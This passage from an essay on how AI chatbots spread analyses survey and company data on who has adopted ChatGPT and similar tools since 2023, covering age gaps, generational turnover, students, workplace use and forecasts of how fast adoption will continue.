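As fewer young women became operators, the occupation aged. Young, white, American-born women made up 68% of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and only 28% in 1940. The number of operators still rose from 135,000 to 153,000 over those years, because Americans were making more calls and many exchanges were still manual. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, when most of the company's telephones already had dials.

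## AI chatbots: who has taken them up since 2023

ChatGPT's early spread depended mostly on individuals deciding to try it. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, people had to visit a website, create an account and think of something to ask. AT&T could move a whole town to dial telephones in one night, but no company could do that with ChatGPT.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports ChatGPT use among American adults from four surveys, conducted in July 2023 and early in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

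| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Chatbot use rose in every age group in every survey. By 2026, people in their thirties and forties were almost as likely to use ChatGPT as people under 30 had been a year earlier.

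The last row isn't fully comparable with the others. Until 2025 the pollsters asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 they asked about several chatbots and reported the share who "ever use" each one. Someone who tried ChatGPT only once, in 2023, would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one. That would make the 2026 figures a little low, although the list of chatbots may have reminded some people of ones they had used.

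### How much of the rise came from turnover

The accounting identity splits a change in use between people who stayed in the population and people who entered or left it. Each year, new adults make up about 1.7% of American adults, and about 1.1% of adults die. Over the roughly 2.6 years between the first and last surveys, ignoring migration, entrants therefore make up about 4.4% of the 2026 population and leavers about 2.9% of the 2023 population.

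Pollsters didn't report use among entrants or leavers separately. Suppose that entrants use ChatGPT at the same 61% rate as other people under 30, and that 5% of the people who died had used it, slightly more than the rate for people over 65. The usage rates among stayers, S1 in 2026 and S0 in 2023, then follow from the totals:

44 = 0.956 × S1 + 0.044 × 61, so S1 = 43.2%

18 = 0.971 × S0 + 0.029 × 5, so S0 = 18.4%

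| Source of the change | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 43.2 − 18.4 | 24.8 |
| Entry | 0.044 × (61 − 43.2) | 0.8 |
| Exit | 0.029 × (18.4 − 5) | 0.4 |
| Total | | 26.0 |

Turnover accounted for about one of the 26 points. The guesses about new adults and people who died make little difference, because even if every new adult used ChatGPT and nobody who died had ever tried it, turnover would account for only about 3 points.

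If no one who was an adult in July 2023 had started or stopped using ChatGPT since then, about 20% of American adults would have used it in 2026. The actual share passed that level within seven months of the first survey.

### Which non-users are switching

The same table gives a rough switching rate for each age group. Among people aged 30 to 49, for example, the share who had not used ChatGPT fell from 79% to 45%. The yearly rate that produces this fall is

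switching rate = 1 − (45/79)^(1/2.6) = about 20%

| Non-users who switched each year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 24% | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 2024–2025 | 26% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 2025–2026 | 7% | 24% | 16% | 10% |
| Whole period | 19% | 20% | 12% | 6% |

Over the whole period, about one in five non-users under 50 started using chatbots each year, compared with about one in 16 non-users over 65. The rate rose among people over 30, as it had among Iowa's corn farmers, but fell sharply among the youngest adults in the last year.

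The new question may explain part of that fall, since young people were the most likely to have tried ChatGPT and stopped using it. But Gallup's separate survey of Generation Z also found little change in how often they used AI between 2025 and 2026. Young people's use probably leveled off, at least for a while, when more than a third of them still weren't using ChatGPT.

These rates are approximate. They subtract people who stopped using ChatGPT from those who started, and a sampling error of two points would greatly change the early rates for people over 65. The age brackets also contain different people at each date. If ages are spread evenly from 18 to 78, about a fifth of the people over 65 in 2026 were under 65 in 2023. If 28% of that fifth used ChatGPT (halfway between the rates for the two oldest groups), then only about 17% of the others did, and the switching rate among people who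 were already over 65 in 2023 was a little over 5% a year.

Among all adults, about 14% of those not using ChatGPT took it up each year. That is higher than the 7 to 9% of offline Americans who went online each year after 2000, but lower than the roughly 18% of people without a smartphone who got one each year between 2011 and 2013. ChatGPT had the advantage of needing no new device, but people have to choose a new phone when their old one wears out, and nothing similar prompts them to try a chatbot.

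Some older people haven't started using chatbots because they don't know they exist. In 2026, 30% of Americans over 65 had heard nothing about chatbots or didn't answer the question, compared with 5% of those under 30. Among older people who had heard at least a little, about a third used one. But people may take several years to start using a chatbot after hearing about it, as farmers did with hybrid corn.

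### Is the age gap widening or closing?

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, concluded that the gap between young and old was growing. They used records of the websites American households visited on their home computers from 2021 to 2024. The company Comscore collects these records from people who install tracking software in return for free programs and other rewards.

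| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Young | Old | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 14.1% | 6.3% | 7.8 points | 2.2 |
| End of 2024 | 24.1% | 10.6% | 13.5 points | 2.3 |

The gap between the younger and older groups widened by nearly six percentage points in a year, but the ratio barely changed. Use grew by about 70% in both groups, which added more points to the younger group because it started from a higher rate. A gap like this usually starts to shrink only after the younger group begins to run out of non-users and the older group gains more points.

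The polls suggest that this happened soon after the browsing records end. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults grew from 29 percentage points in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, then fell to 42 in 2026. The ratio of the youngest group's rate to the oldest group's fell throughout, from about 8 to about 3. A researcher with data only up to the end of 2024 had good reason to see a growing divide, but another year of data would have changed that conclusion.

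The browsing records used by Blank and colleagues cover only households that had been browsing for at least six months in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of these households had used ChatGPT, and none of that growth could come from new households replacing old ones. It could still come from a child growing up in the household, because the records identify computers rather than people. The records also leave out phones and work computers, which helps explain why the figures are lower than in the polls.

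Blank and colleagues also checked whether a household's earlier habits predicted its use of ChatGPT. They worked out how much time each household spent in 2021 on websites that mostly offered things ChatGPT can do, such as explaining a topic or helping with homework. Among the third of households that spent the most time on these sites, 20% had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 12% among the third that spent the least.

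This doesn't explain much of the age gap. Young households had spent 11.7% of their browsing time on such sites, and old households 9.9%. Based on the researchers' estimate of how strongly browsing predicts adoption, that difference would account for less than half a point of the 13.5-point gap. Older people were doing many of the same things online as younger people, but were slower to try using a chatbot for them.

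Evidence from other countries mostly fits the American pattern. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in the summer of 2025 for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025). Chatbot use in the past year ranged from 92% among people aged 18 to 34 to 61% among those aged 65 or over. These levels are far too high for Italy as a whole, because people chose to take part after seeing the survey in the news or online, and 69% of them were graduates. But even in this unusually keen sample, the age groups fall in the same order as in the United States. Lack of competence was a key obstacle for 40% of respondents.

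OpenAI's records cover far more countries, but only for ChatGPT. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people aged 35 and over rose in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, typically by about five percentage points. The increase was more than ten points in France and Czechia but small in most of Southeast Asia.

These figures cover only users who gave their age. Some of the increase also comes from existing users who turned 35 during the year. That can't explain why France changed so much more than Southeast Asia. Many older French people were therefore probably either signing up or using ChatGPT more.

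### AI in the search results

Many people encounter AI without signing up for anything, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. This is an example of supplier-led switching. Pew Research Center's 2026 survey asked about these summaries as well as chatbots.

| | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
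| Ever read AI search summaries | 60% | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Not sure whether they read them | 10% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 14% |

Young adults were almost three times as likely as people over 65 to use a chatbot, but less than twice as likely to read the summaries. The share who read the summaries was 15 percentage points higher than the share who used a chatbot among the oldest adults, but only 6 points higher among the youngest.

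Some people who answered "not sure" probably read them without knowing what they are. But nearly half of people over 65 said they don't read them at all, and about a tenth of that age group isn't online.

The two rows also reflect different amounts of effort. Someone who glances at an AI summary while looking for a plumber has used AI for the first time, in that she has read something it wrote, but she hasn't learned to ask it for anything. The experience may lead her to trust chatbots more, or she may decide she doesn't want to use AI beyond that. The survey can't show which is more common.

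### How much people use chatbots once they start

Chatbots might gain new users because people change their habits, while intensive use grows only as a new generation replaces older ones. Near-constant internet use may be spreading in this second way. If intensive chatbot use is too, the youngest adults should be using chatbots much more intensively than everyone else.

By the simplest measure, daily use, young adults don't lead the next age group in taking up chatbots. In 2026, 31% of Americans under 30 used a chatbot every day, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49, a difference small enough to be chance. Young adults do lead in being online almost constantly. Daily chatbot use was 19% among people aged 50 to 64 and 7% among those over 65.

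These percentages depend on both how many people in each age group use chatbots and how many of those users do so daily. Dividing each percentage by the share of that age group who use chatbots at all gives a better idea of how common daily use is among users.

| Among chatbot users, roughly how many | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one every day | 47% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
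| Search for information | 82% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Get medical advice | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Get news | 23% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 52% | 56% | 43% | 22% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Feel extremely or very confident using one | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |

Among chatbot users, older people are at least as likely as younger ones to use them for looking things up, medical advice and news. For medical advice, this may be because older people have more health problems to ask about. For all three uses, the age groups differ mainly in how many people have started using chatbots.

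Emotional support looks different, with users under 30 about three times as likely as users over 50 to turn to a chatbot for it. Young people may keep this habit as they age, in which case it would spread slowly, as new generations replace old ones. Among all adults, including non-users, 20% of those under 30 and 2% of those over 65 use chatbots this way. If everyone kept their present habit and new adults continued to start at 20%, the national share would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. Young people may instead drop the habit as they get older, because people in their twenties go through more break-ups and job searches than people in their sixties.

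Older users are also less confident in their ability, and the same seems true of regular internet users in England. These are people's own ratings of their ability.

No American adult has yet grown up with chatbots from early childhood. People aged 18 to 29 in early 2026 were between 14 and 26 when ChatGPT came out. People who learn to read with a chatbot might use it in ways that today's 25-year-olds don't, but surveys of adults couldn't detect this before the late 2030s.

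Young people's share of chatbot use looks larger when use is measured in messages rather than days. In July 2025, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages worldwide, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). This is consistent with the American polls, because ChatGPT's users worldwide may be younger than its American ones, and because a student doing a problem set can send 50 messages in an evening, while a manager who asks for one summary each morning counts equally as a daily user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages early that year, although older users were gaining.

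### What people change after they sign up

Companies that run chatbots can follow the same accounts over time, which pollsters usually can't do with people. Their researchers group accounts by sign-up date and call each group a cohort, which is different from a birth cohort. A 60-year-old who opened an account last week belongs to the newest sign-up cohort, but she was already in the adult population, so her sign-up reflects a change of habit rather than generational replacement.

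*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of this kind. The economist David Deming, one of its co-authors, wrote in a blog post that use had shifted from work towards private life. In the year from June 2024, work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages grew eightfold, which raised the non-work share from about half of all messages to 73%.

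The shift toward private use of ChatGPT could have happened because new users were less interested in using it for work, or because existing users found more private uses for it. Deming reports that more than two thirds of the shift occurred within sign-up cohorts, so most of it came from existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for.

Existing users also became more active over time, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, attributes to better models and the discovery of new uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users in a newer group sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

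The second of those numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a user had ever tried, so the count could never fall. A user who tried four kinds in her first month and one new kind in each later month would have doubled her total after five months, even if she had given up the first four. The message figure is better evidence because it can fall. But only accounts from the first six or seven weeks of the sample were old enough to have six months of data, and OpenAI left out people who sent nothing in the four weeks after signing up.

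Other researchers have found that people hardly change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, between April and September 2024. They chose people who had not used it in the previous three months, so that most would be new users, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last.

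Copilot use changed quickly, mostly because later arrivals used it differently from people who had started earlier. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49% in six months, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Users' sentences became about one and a half times as long overall, but individual users lengthened theirs by only 6 to 10%. Individuals' mix of tasks also changed much less than the overall mix did.

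Even in their early conversations, heavy users brought more professional and creative work than light users and wrote longer sentences. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that these differences are more inherent than learned. They also found that people tried 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first, perhaps because they had found what worked for them.

This conflicts with OpenAI's results less than it appears to. A person can settle into a few favourite tasks and still send more messages about them, and the number of different tasks she has ever tried can double while the number she does each week falls. The clearest disagreement is over what people use chatbots for, since ChatGPT's existing users moved towards personal uses while Copilot's changed little.

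The two studies also covered different products and lengths of time. Six months in 2024 may have been too short for people to notice how much chatbots were improving. Averages can also hide changes if some people shifted towards using chatbots for work and others shifted away from it. Still, the Copilot results give us reason to doubt that people who try a chatbot will steadily become expert users.

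Most of the newcomers who changed Copilot's overall pattern were adults who had waited longer before trying it, since few of them can have turned 18 in those six months. Their arrival therefore counts as switching rather than generational replacement. Even if individual users change their habits as little as this study suggests, depth of use could still grow quickly as different kinds of adults join.

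Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, compared newer and older accounts in one week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were seven percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Their conversations were also about five points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. This gap in success was three points when the researchers compared conversations about the same narrow task, and four when they also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of use.

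That may mean people get better with practice. But the comparison was made on a single date, so it has the same weakness as an age gap measured that way. Early customers may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results have probably left. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The ChatGPT data follow the same cohorts over time, and there people's use shifted away from work the longer they stayed, the opposite of what comparing old and new Claude users would suggest.

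Time spent is another rough measure of depth. The research group Epoch AI reports in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* that users of the ChatGPT app spent an average of 17 minutes a day in it in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. Over the year to November, the number of weekly users roughly tripled. Most of the growth in total use therefore came from more people using ChatGPT. But newcomers still trying it out may have held the average down while longer-standing users spent more time on it.

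### Do students keep the habit?

Students took up chatbots faster than almost any other group. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, in winter 2024–25. Of the 634 students in their analysis, 83% were using AI for their studies that semester, but only 9% said they had started before spring 2023.

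The same students recalled when they started using AI, so the rise comes from people changing their habits. It implies that each year more than half of those not yet using AI started, a rate of adoption close to that of Iowa's farmers in the late 1930s. The students may misremember the dates, and those who answered the survey may have been keener on AI than the three quarters of the college who didn't.

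Even among young students, AI use varied by subject, from 54% in literature to 87% in the natural sciences. That gap is wider than the one the polls found between Americans under 30 and those aged 50 to 64. Only 37% of students used AI at least a few times a week, so many were occasional users. Another 6% had used it for their studies in an earlier semester but had since stopped.

A forecast depends heavily on what these students do after they leave. Researchers don't seem to have followed any group of students past graduation yet, and they have had little time to do so. The first students to have ChatGPT for almost all of a four-year degree started in the autumn of 2022 and graduated in 2026.

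Some student use may depend on having assignments to do. Deming reports that tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages and that the share rises and falls with the school year. On Claude, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to winter breaks in some countries.

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that among Americans aged 14 to 29, 56% of school students used AI at least once a week, compared with 48% of the adults. People may use it less once they leave school, or the younger ones may belong to a keener cohort and keep using it. As with driving licences, we can't tell which from a survey taken on one date.

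Graduates could use chatbots as much as they did as students but for entirely different tasks, such as spreadsheets instead of essays. Researchers who follow graduates will therefore have to ask what they use AI for as well as how often.

### The youngest adults expect the most harm

Many young Americans use AI but dislike it, although people who expect generational turnover to spread AI usually assume that young people are comfortable with it.

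| Expected effect of AI on society over 20 years | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Positive | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |

Among people who had an opinion, about 52% of those under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 43 to 44% in every other age group. Older people were less likely to have an opinion, but that doesn't explain the difference, since these figures exclude people who weren't sure. Young adults were also the most likely to expect harm to themselves, at 37%. They were almost evenly split on whether chatbots helped or hurt their creativity, while older groups more often thought chatbots helped.

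Gallup surveyed nearly 3,500 members of Generation Z aged 13 to 28 in 2025 and more than 1,500 aged 14 to 29 in 2026, and found that their feelings about AI had worsened within a year. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* found them more anxious than excited about AI in 2025, and its *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) reported that 47% of them used it weekly.

| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
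| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% |

Use hardly changed over the same year, even though excitement dropped by more than a third. In 2026, 51% used AI at least weekly, and Gallup considers the frequency of use statistically similar to the year before.

Even daily users became less excited about AI, by 18 points, though anger is much more common among non-users (59%) than daily users (18%). The share of Gen Z who agreed that AI helps them work faster fell by ten points, to 56%, and eight in ten thought that using AI to save time would likely make learning harder in future.

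Worry about jobs may explain some of Gen Z's anger about AI. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski said the oldest members of the generation were the angriest and linked this to their prospects for entry-level work. Among Gen Z workers, the share who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%.

For now, dislike of AI is a poor predictor of whether young people as a group will use it. They may feel they have no choice, since 52% of the school students thought they would need to know how to use it in further education. Attitudes may matter more for those who still haven't started. If the young non-users of 2026 mostly object to AI, they will be harder to persuade than people who simply hadn't got round to trying it, and use among young adults could settle well below 100%.

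If all adults kept their 2026 habits and 61% of each new group of adults used ChatGPT, generational turnover would raise total use by about 0.7 percentage points a year and could never take it above 61%. Between 2025 and 2026, use rose by ten points, nearly all of it because people changed their habits.

### School rules and the next generation of users

Schools can also affect the habits that children bring into adulthood. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 74% of school students said their school had rules about AI, up from 51% a year earlier. At schools with rules, 65% said they could use AI for schoolwork, at least in some classes or for some assignments, up from 55%. By these figures, about 48% of all students had permission under school rules, up from 28%. The share whose school had rules but gave them no clear permission also rose, from about 23% to 26%.

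A ban might considerably reduce students' use of AI while it applies to them. Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how likely they would be to use AI under different rules. The likelihood they reported was 39 percentage points lower under an outright ban than with no restrictions. These are stated intentions, and students may not want to admit that they would break a rule, so the real effect could be smaller.

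If every American school banned AI, and this cut use among new adults by the full 39 points and they never caught up, adult use would be about 0.7 points lower for each year the ban lasted. After a decade it would be nearly seven points lower, which is less than the rise in adults' use of ChatGPT between 2025 and 2026. The effect would be smaller if students started using AI as soon as they left school.

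Children also pick up habits at home, where school rules don't apply. Gallup found that school students whose parents use AI often are much more likely to use it daily or weekly. Parents may be setting an example, or the families may simply have similar interests and incomes. If parents' example matters, as it seems to have for newspaper reading, adults who take up AI now will make the next generation more likely to use it from the start.

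## AI at work and the forecasts of how fast it will spread

People over 30 who use chatbots at work today were in their mid-twenties or older when ChatGPT came out, so most of them changed how they did a job they already knew. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 43% of employed Americans aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for tasks at work, as did 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those aged 65 or over, compared with 41% of those under 30.

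Workers in their twenties are no more likely to use AI at work than workers in their thirties and forties, so generational turnover can't add much to its use at present. Suppose 38% of continuing workers, 41% of new workers and 20% of retiring workers use chatbots for work, and one in 43 workers is replaced each year. Turnover would then raise the share of workers who use chatbots by about half a percentage point a year, nearly all of it from retirements.

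Use at work has grown much faster than that. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. The figures come from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Nearly all of that 4.5-point increase must have come from people who were already working.

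Other surveys give quite different levels of AI use at work, mainly because they count different things. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in summer 2026 and counted those who used AI for work at least monthly. A Gallup study described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) counted weekly users. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in early summer 2025. The Irish figures come from *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (The Irish Times, 2026).

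| Source | Workers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordqvist | American | Using generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Lazer and colleagues | American | At least monthly | 45% |
| Chalfant | American | At least weekly | 28% |
| Suh and Oh | Korean | Ever, for work | 52% |
| Suh and Oh | Korean | In the past week | 37% |
| The Irish Times | Irish | In the course of work | About a third |

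Almost half of the Irish users said they used AI every day, or about one in six of all Irish workers. Lazer and colleagues recruited respondents online instead of drawing a random sample, so their estimate of overall AI use is less certain than one would expect from the survey's size.

### Does the age gap at work come from age or from the job?

The age gap disappears or reverses among office workers. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports a survey by the firm Seramount of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers. Among workers aged 29 or under, 58% used AI in their current roles, compared with 63% of millennials, 67% of Generation X and 60% of baby boomers.

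Part of the reason may be that young people more often work in shops and restaurants, where a chatbot is less useful. These jobs lower young people's rate of AI use in a survey of all workers but not in a survey of office workers. The baby boomers who still have office jobs are also a select group, since some who disliked new software may have retired.

Lin reports a Wharton professor's view that using AI is also riskier for young workers, and describes research suggesting that they have some reason to fear a stigma. When a senior lawyer drafts a contract with a chatbot, she has already shown that she can write one herself, but colleagues may wonder whether a trainee who does the same can. Similarly, among Messeri's geologists, those in secure positions were the first to work on a disreputable theory.

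Korea looks very different. Suh and Oh compared workers of similar education, income and experience in the same kinds of occupation and industry, and found that those in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted generative AI than those in their fifties. The gap with workers in their fifties was 23 points for workers in their thirties and 14 for those in their forties. Workers over 60 were about as likely to have adopted it as those in their fifties.

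This comparison is a little artificial because it holds experience equal, and no 25-year-old has 30 years of experience. The survey is also more than a year older than the US white-collar figures, and older Koreans may have caught up since. But the comparison shows that differences in jobs don't always explain the age gap.

### How much of the work AI does

The American tracker also estimates that in May 2026, workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use it for 14% of their working time, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week, and save about two hours.

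Individual workers varied widely around this average. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers saved at least eight hours a week and accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Only 25% of workers aged 18 to 24 saved at least an hour, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 44 and 28% of those aged 45 to 64. Workers estimated these savings themselves and may have overstated them.

In Korea, AI users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, but about half of them saved none. The time saved did not clearly differ by age, but it fell by about one percentage point with each extra ten years of experience. The gap between young and old in Korea is therefore mainly in whether people use AI at all, though young users reported larger increases in output.

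Suh and Oh found almost no relationship between the time workers saved with AI and any change in their output (a correlation of 0.008). They concluded that people mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. A company can therefore have staff who use AI without having reorganised any work.

American employees also describe a limited change. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in the time they spend working with others (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In another American survey, AI use was common across professions but shallow within them, and it depended heavily on a person's willingness to learn (Dolan, 2026, *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*).

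Employers seem to expect more work once most of their staff use AI. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. But demanding employers may have pushed their staff to adopt AI, so we can't tell whether the higher expectations or the AI use came first.

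### Old companies and new ones

Companies and their workers can adopt AI separately. An employee may write reports with a chatbot on her own phone without telling anyone, and an insurer may put AI into its claims system even if most of its staff never use a chatbot. We therefore can't infer how many companies have adopted AI from the share of workers who use it.

New companies can replace old ones much faster than one generation of workers replaces another. How much company turnover contributes to the spread of AI depends on whether we count companies or their workers.

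Suppose no company has organised its work around AI at the start. Five years later, 10% of the surviving companies and 50% of the new ones have done so. New companies make up 30% of all companies but employ only 10% of workers because they are small. If large and small companies in each group reorganise equally often, the accounting identity gives these results.

| | Total reorganised | From surviving companies | From new companies |
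|---|---|---|---|
| Counting companies | 22% | 10 points | 12 points |
| Counting workers | 14% | 10 points | 4 points |

New companies account for more than half of the change by the first count and less than a third by the second, although both rows are for the same economy. The count of workers is more useful for forecasting how most people will work.

New companies have the advantage of starting without old procedures. But many new mills chose water power over steam, and accountants who start a new practice may likewise set it up much like their last employer's.

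Competition could make new companies matter more than their initial size suggests. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on how quickly AI will change the economy, suggests that nimble start-ups, or companies willing to ignore the rules, might adopt AI early and outcompete more cautious rivals. If these early adopters grow quickly, work could change without the cautious companies changing. But the new companies may well employ the same people. A 50-year-old's move from a bank to a start-up run largely by AI counts as turnover among companies and as switching among workers.

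Old companies can also survive for a long time without changing. In *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026) compared the skills in job advertisements with those on workers' résumés and found that gaps between the two help explain why some firms with little prospect of growth keep running outdated systems. Because these firms survive, new companies replace old ones more slowly than a simple account of competition would predict.

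### Does AI suit the skills people already have?

Older workers moved readily into factory jobs after 1900 but rarely into computer-intensive ones after 1980. Whether AI follows the first pattern or the second depends on how specific the skills it requires are, and there is a reasonable case for either.

Using a chatbot seems to require few new skills. People instruct it in ordinary language, and much of the skill in using it well is knowing the subject. A payroll clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the tax office needs to know what the letter should contain and to notice if it cites the wrong rule. She learned this by doing payroll, and a graduate who has used chatbots since school may not know it. The strong showing of Generation X in white-collar jobs is consistent with this, as is the lack of a clear age difference in the time Korean users saved.

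Workers may still need some training. About a third of the American users in the survey by Lazer and colleagues had received formal training from their employer. Of these, 83% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without training. Employers may have trained the people who had most to gain, so training probably explains only part of the difference. Even if training explained the whole difference, a course is a much smaller obstacle than a second degree.

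The case for high skill specificity rests on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. To use them well, someone has to decide which work to hand over, describe it precisely, check the results and change what everyone else does, and few payroll clerks have had to do this. Agrawal and colleagues found that shortages of managerial and coordination skills, as well as technical skills, hold back the spread of new technologies.

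The Korean results also fit this view, since experienced workers saved less time than newer ones. Their knowledge may not have helped them use AI, or they may already have been quick at the work. In the same survey, 36% of users said their output had fallen, and about two fifths of them blamed their own lack of practice with AI.

Still, a shortage of managerial skill doesn't mean that AI's spread has to wait for the next generation, because older workers are more likely to have run a team. An AI agent needs much the same supervision as a capable new employee who doesn't yet know the company. If managing agents is like managing people, most of the workers with the right skills are in mid-career and new entrants will have to catch up, but if it is more like programming, younger workers will have the advantage.

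The answer may also change over time. Agrawal and colleagues found that skill gaps are wide when firms first adopt a technology, narrow as firms and workers adjust, and widen again once the technology is old. Wide gaps in 2026 would therefore not show that AI's skill specificity is permanently high. But the pattern comes from digital technologies in general, and AI could behave differently. If AI agents change so much each year that last year's methods stop working, the gaps may never narrow much.

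### If employers hire fewer young people

Generational turnover requires employers to hire the new generation. AI agents could reduce this hiring, because the tasks they do best are often ones that companies used to give to their newest staff.

Suppose a firm has 43 employees, and one retires each year. If it replaces every retiree with a graduate, these graduates make up 23% of its staff after ten years. If it replaces only every second retiree, they make up 13% of a smaller staff. A change that depends on the graduates' skills would then spread through the firm slightly more than half as fast. Telephone companies cut their hiring of young operators by at least half when they installed dial equipment.

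Young workers are more pessimistic than older ones about what AI will do to their jobs. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64. Expectations also differed by seniority, with 22% of workers who had limited experience and mostly followed instructions expecting only a negative effect, compared with 9% of those who set strategy for their organisation.

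These are workers' expectations, not hiring records, and they could be wrong. But if they are right, AI could make new skills more valuable while reducing the number of beginners who get a chance to use them. Existing workers would then have to do more of the adapting, even if they aren't good at it.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that these effects will be slow even if the technology keeps improving rapidly.

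They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models mainly speed up the first. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

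Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. For example, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Safety concerns can delay adoption further. *Lab vs. Life* repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that has used a tool like this will want to test the next one for longer.

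This argument that AI will take decades to spread doesn't depend on older workers retiring. Learning takes time at any age, and a new generation of air traffic controllers would inherit the same old equipment. A slow forecast doesn't imply that AI spreads through generational turnover, because people can also be slow to change their habits.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples actually shows how quickly depth of use can change. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 and had ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything new or break the habit that had held them back, because OpenAI had changed the product for them, as AT&T did with the dial.

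Time spent with AI has also grown since they first made their argument. They cited an estimate that Americans used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their work hours in August 2024. If that estimate is comparable with the tracker's 6.3% for May 2026, the share at least nearly doubled in under two years. This is fast growth, but more than 90% of work hours still don't involve AI, so both sides of the argument can find support in these figures.

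### The case that habits won't matter

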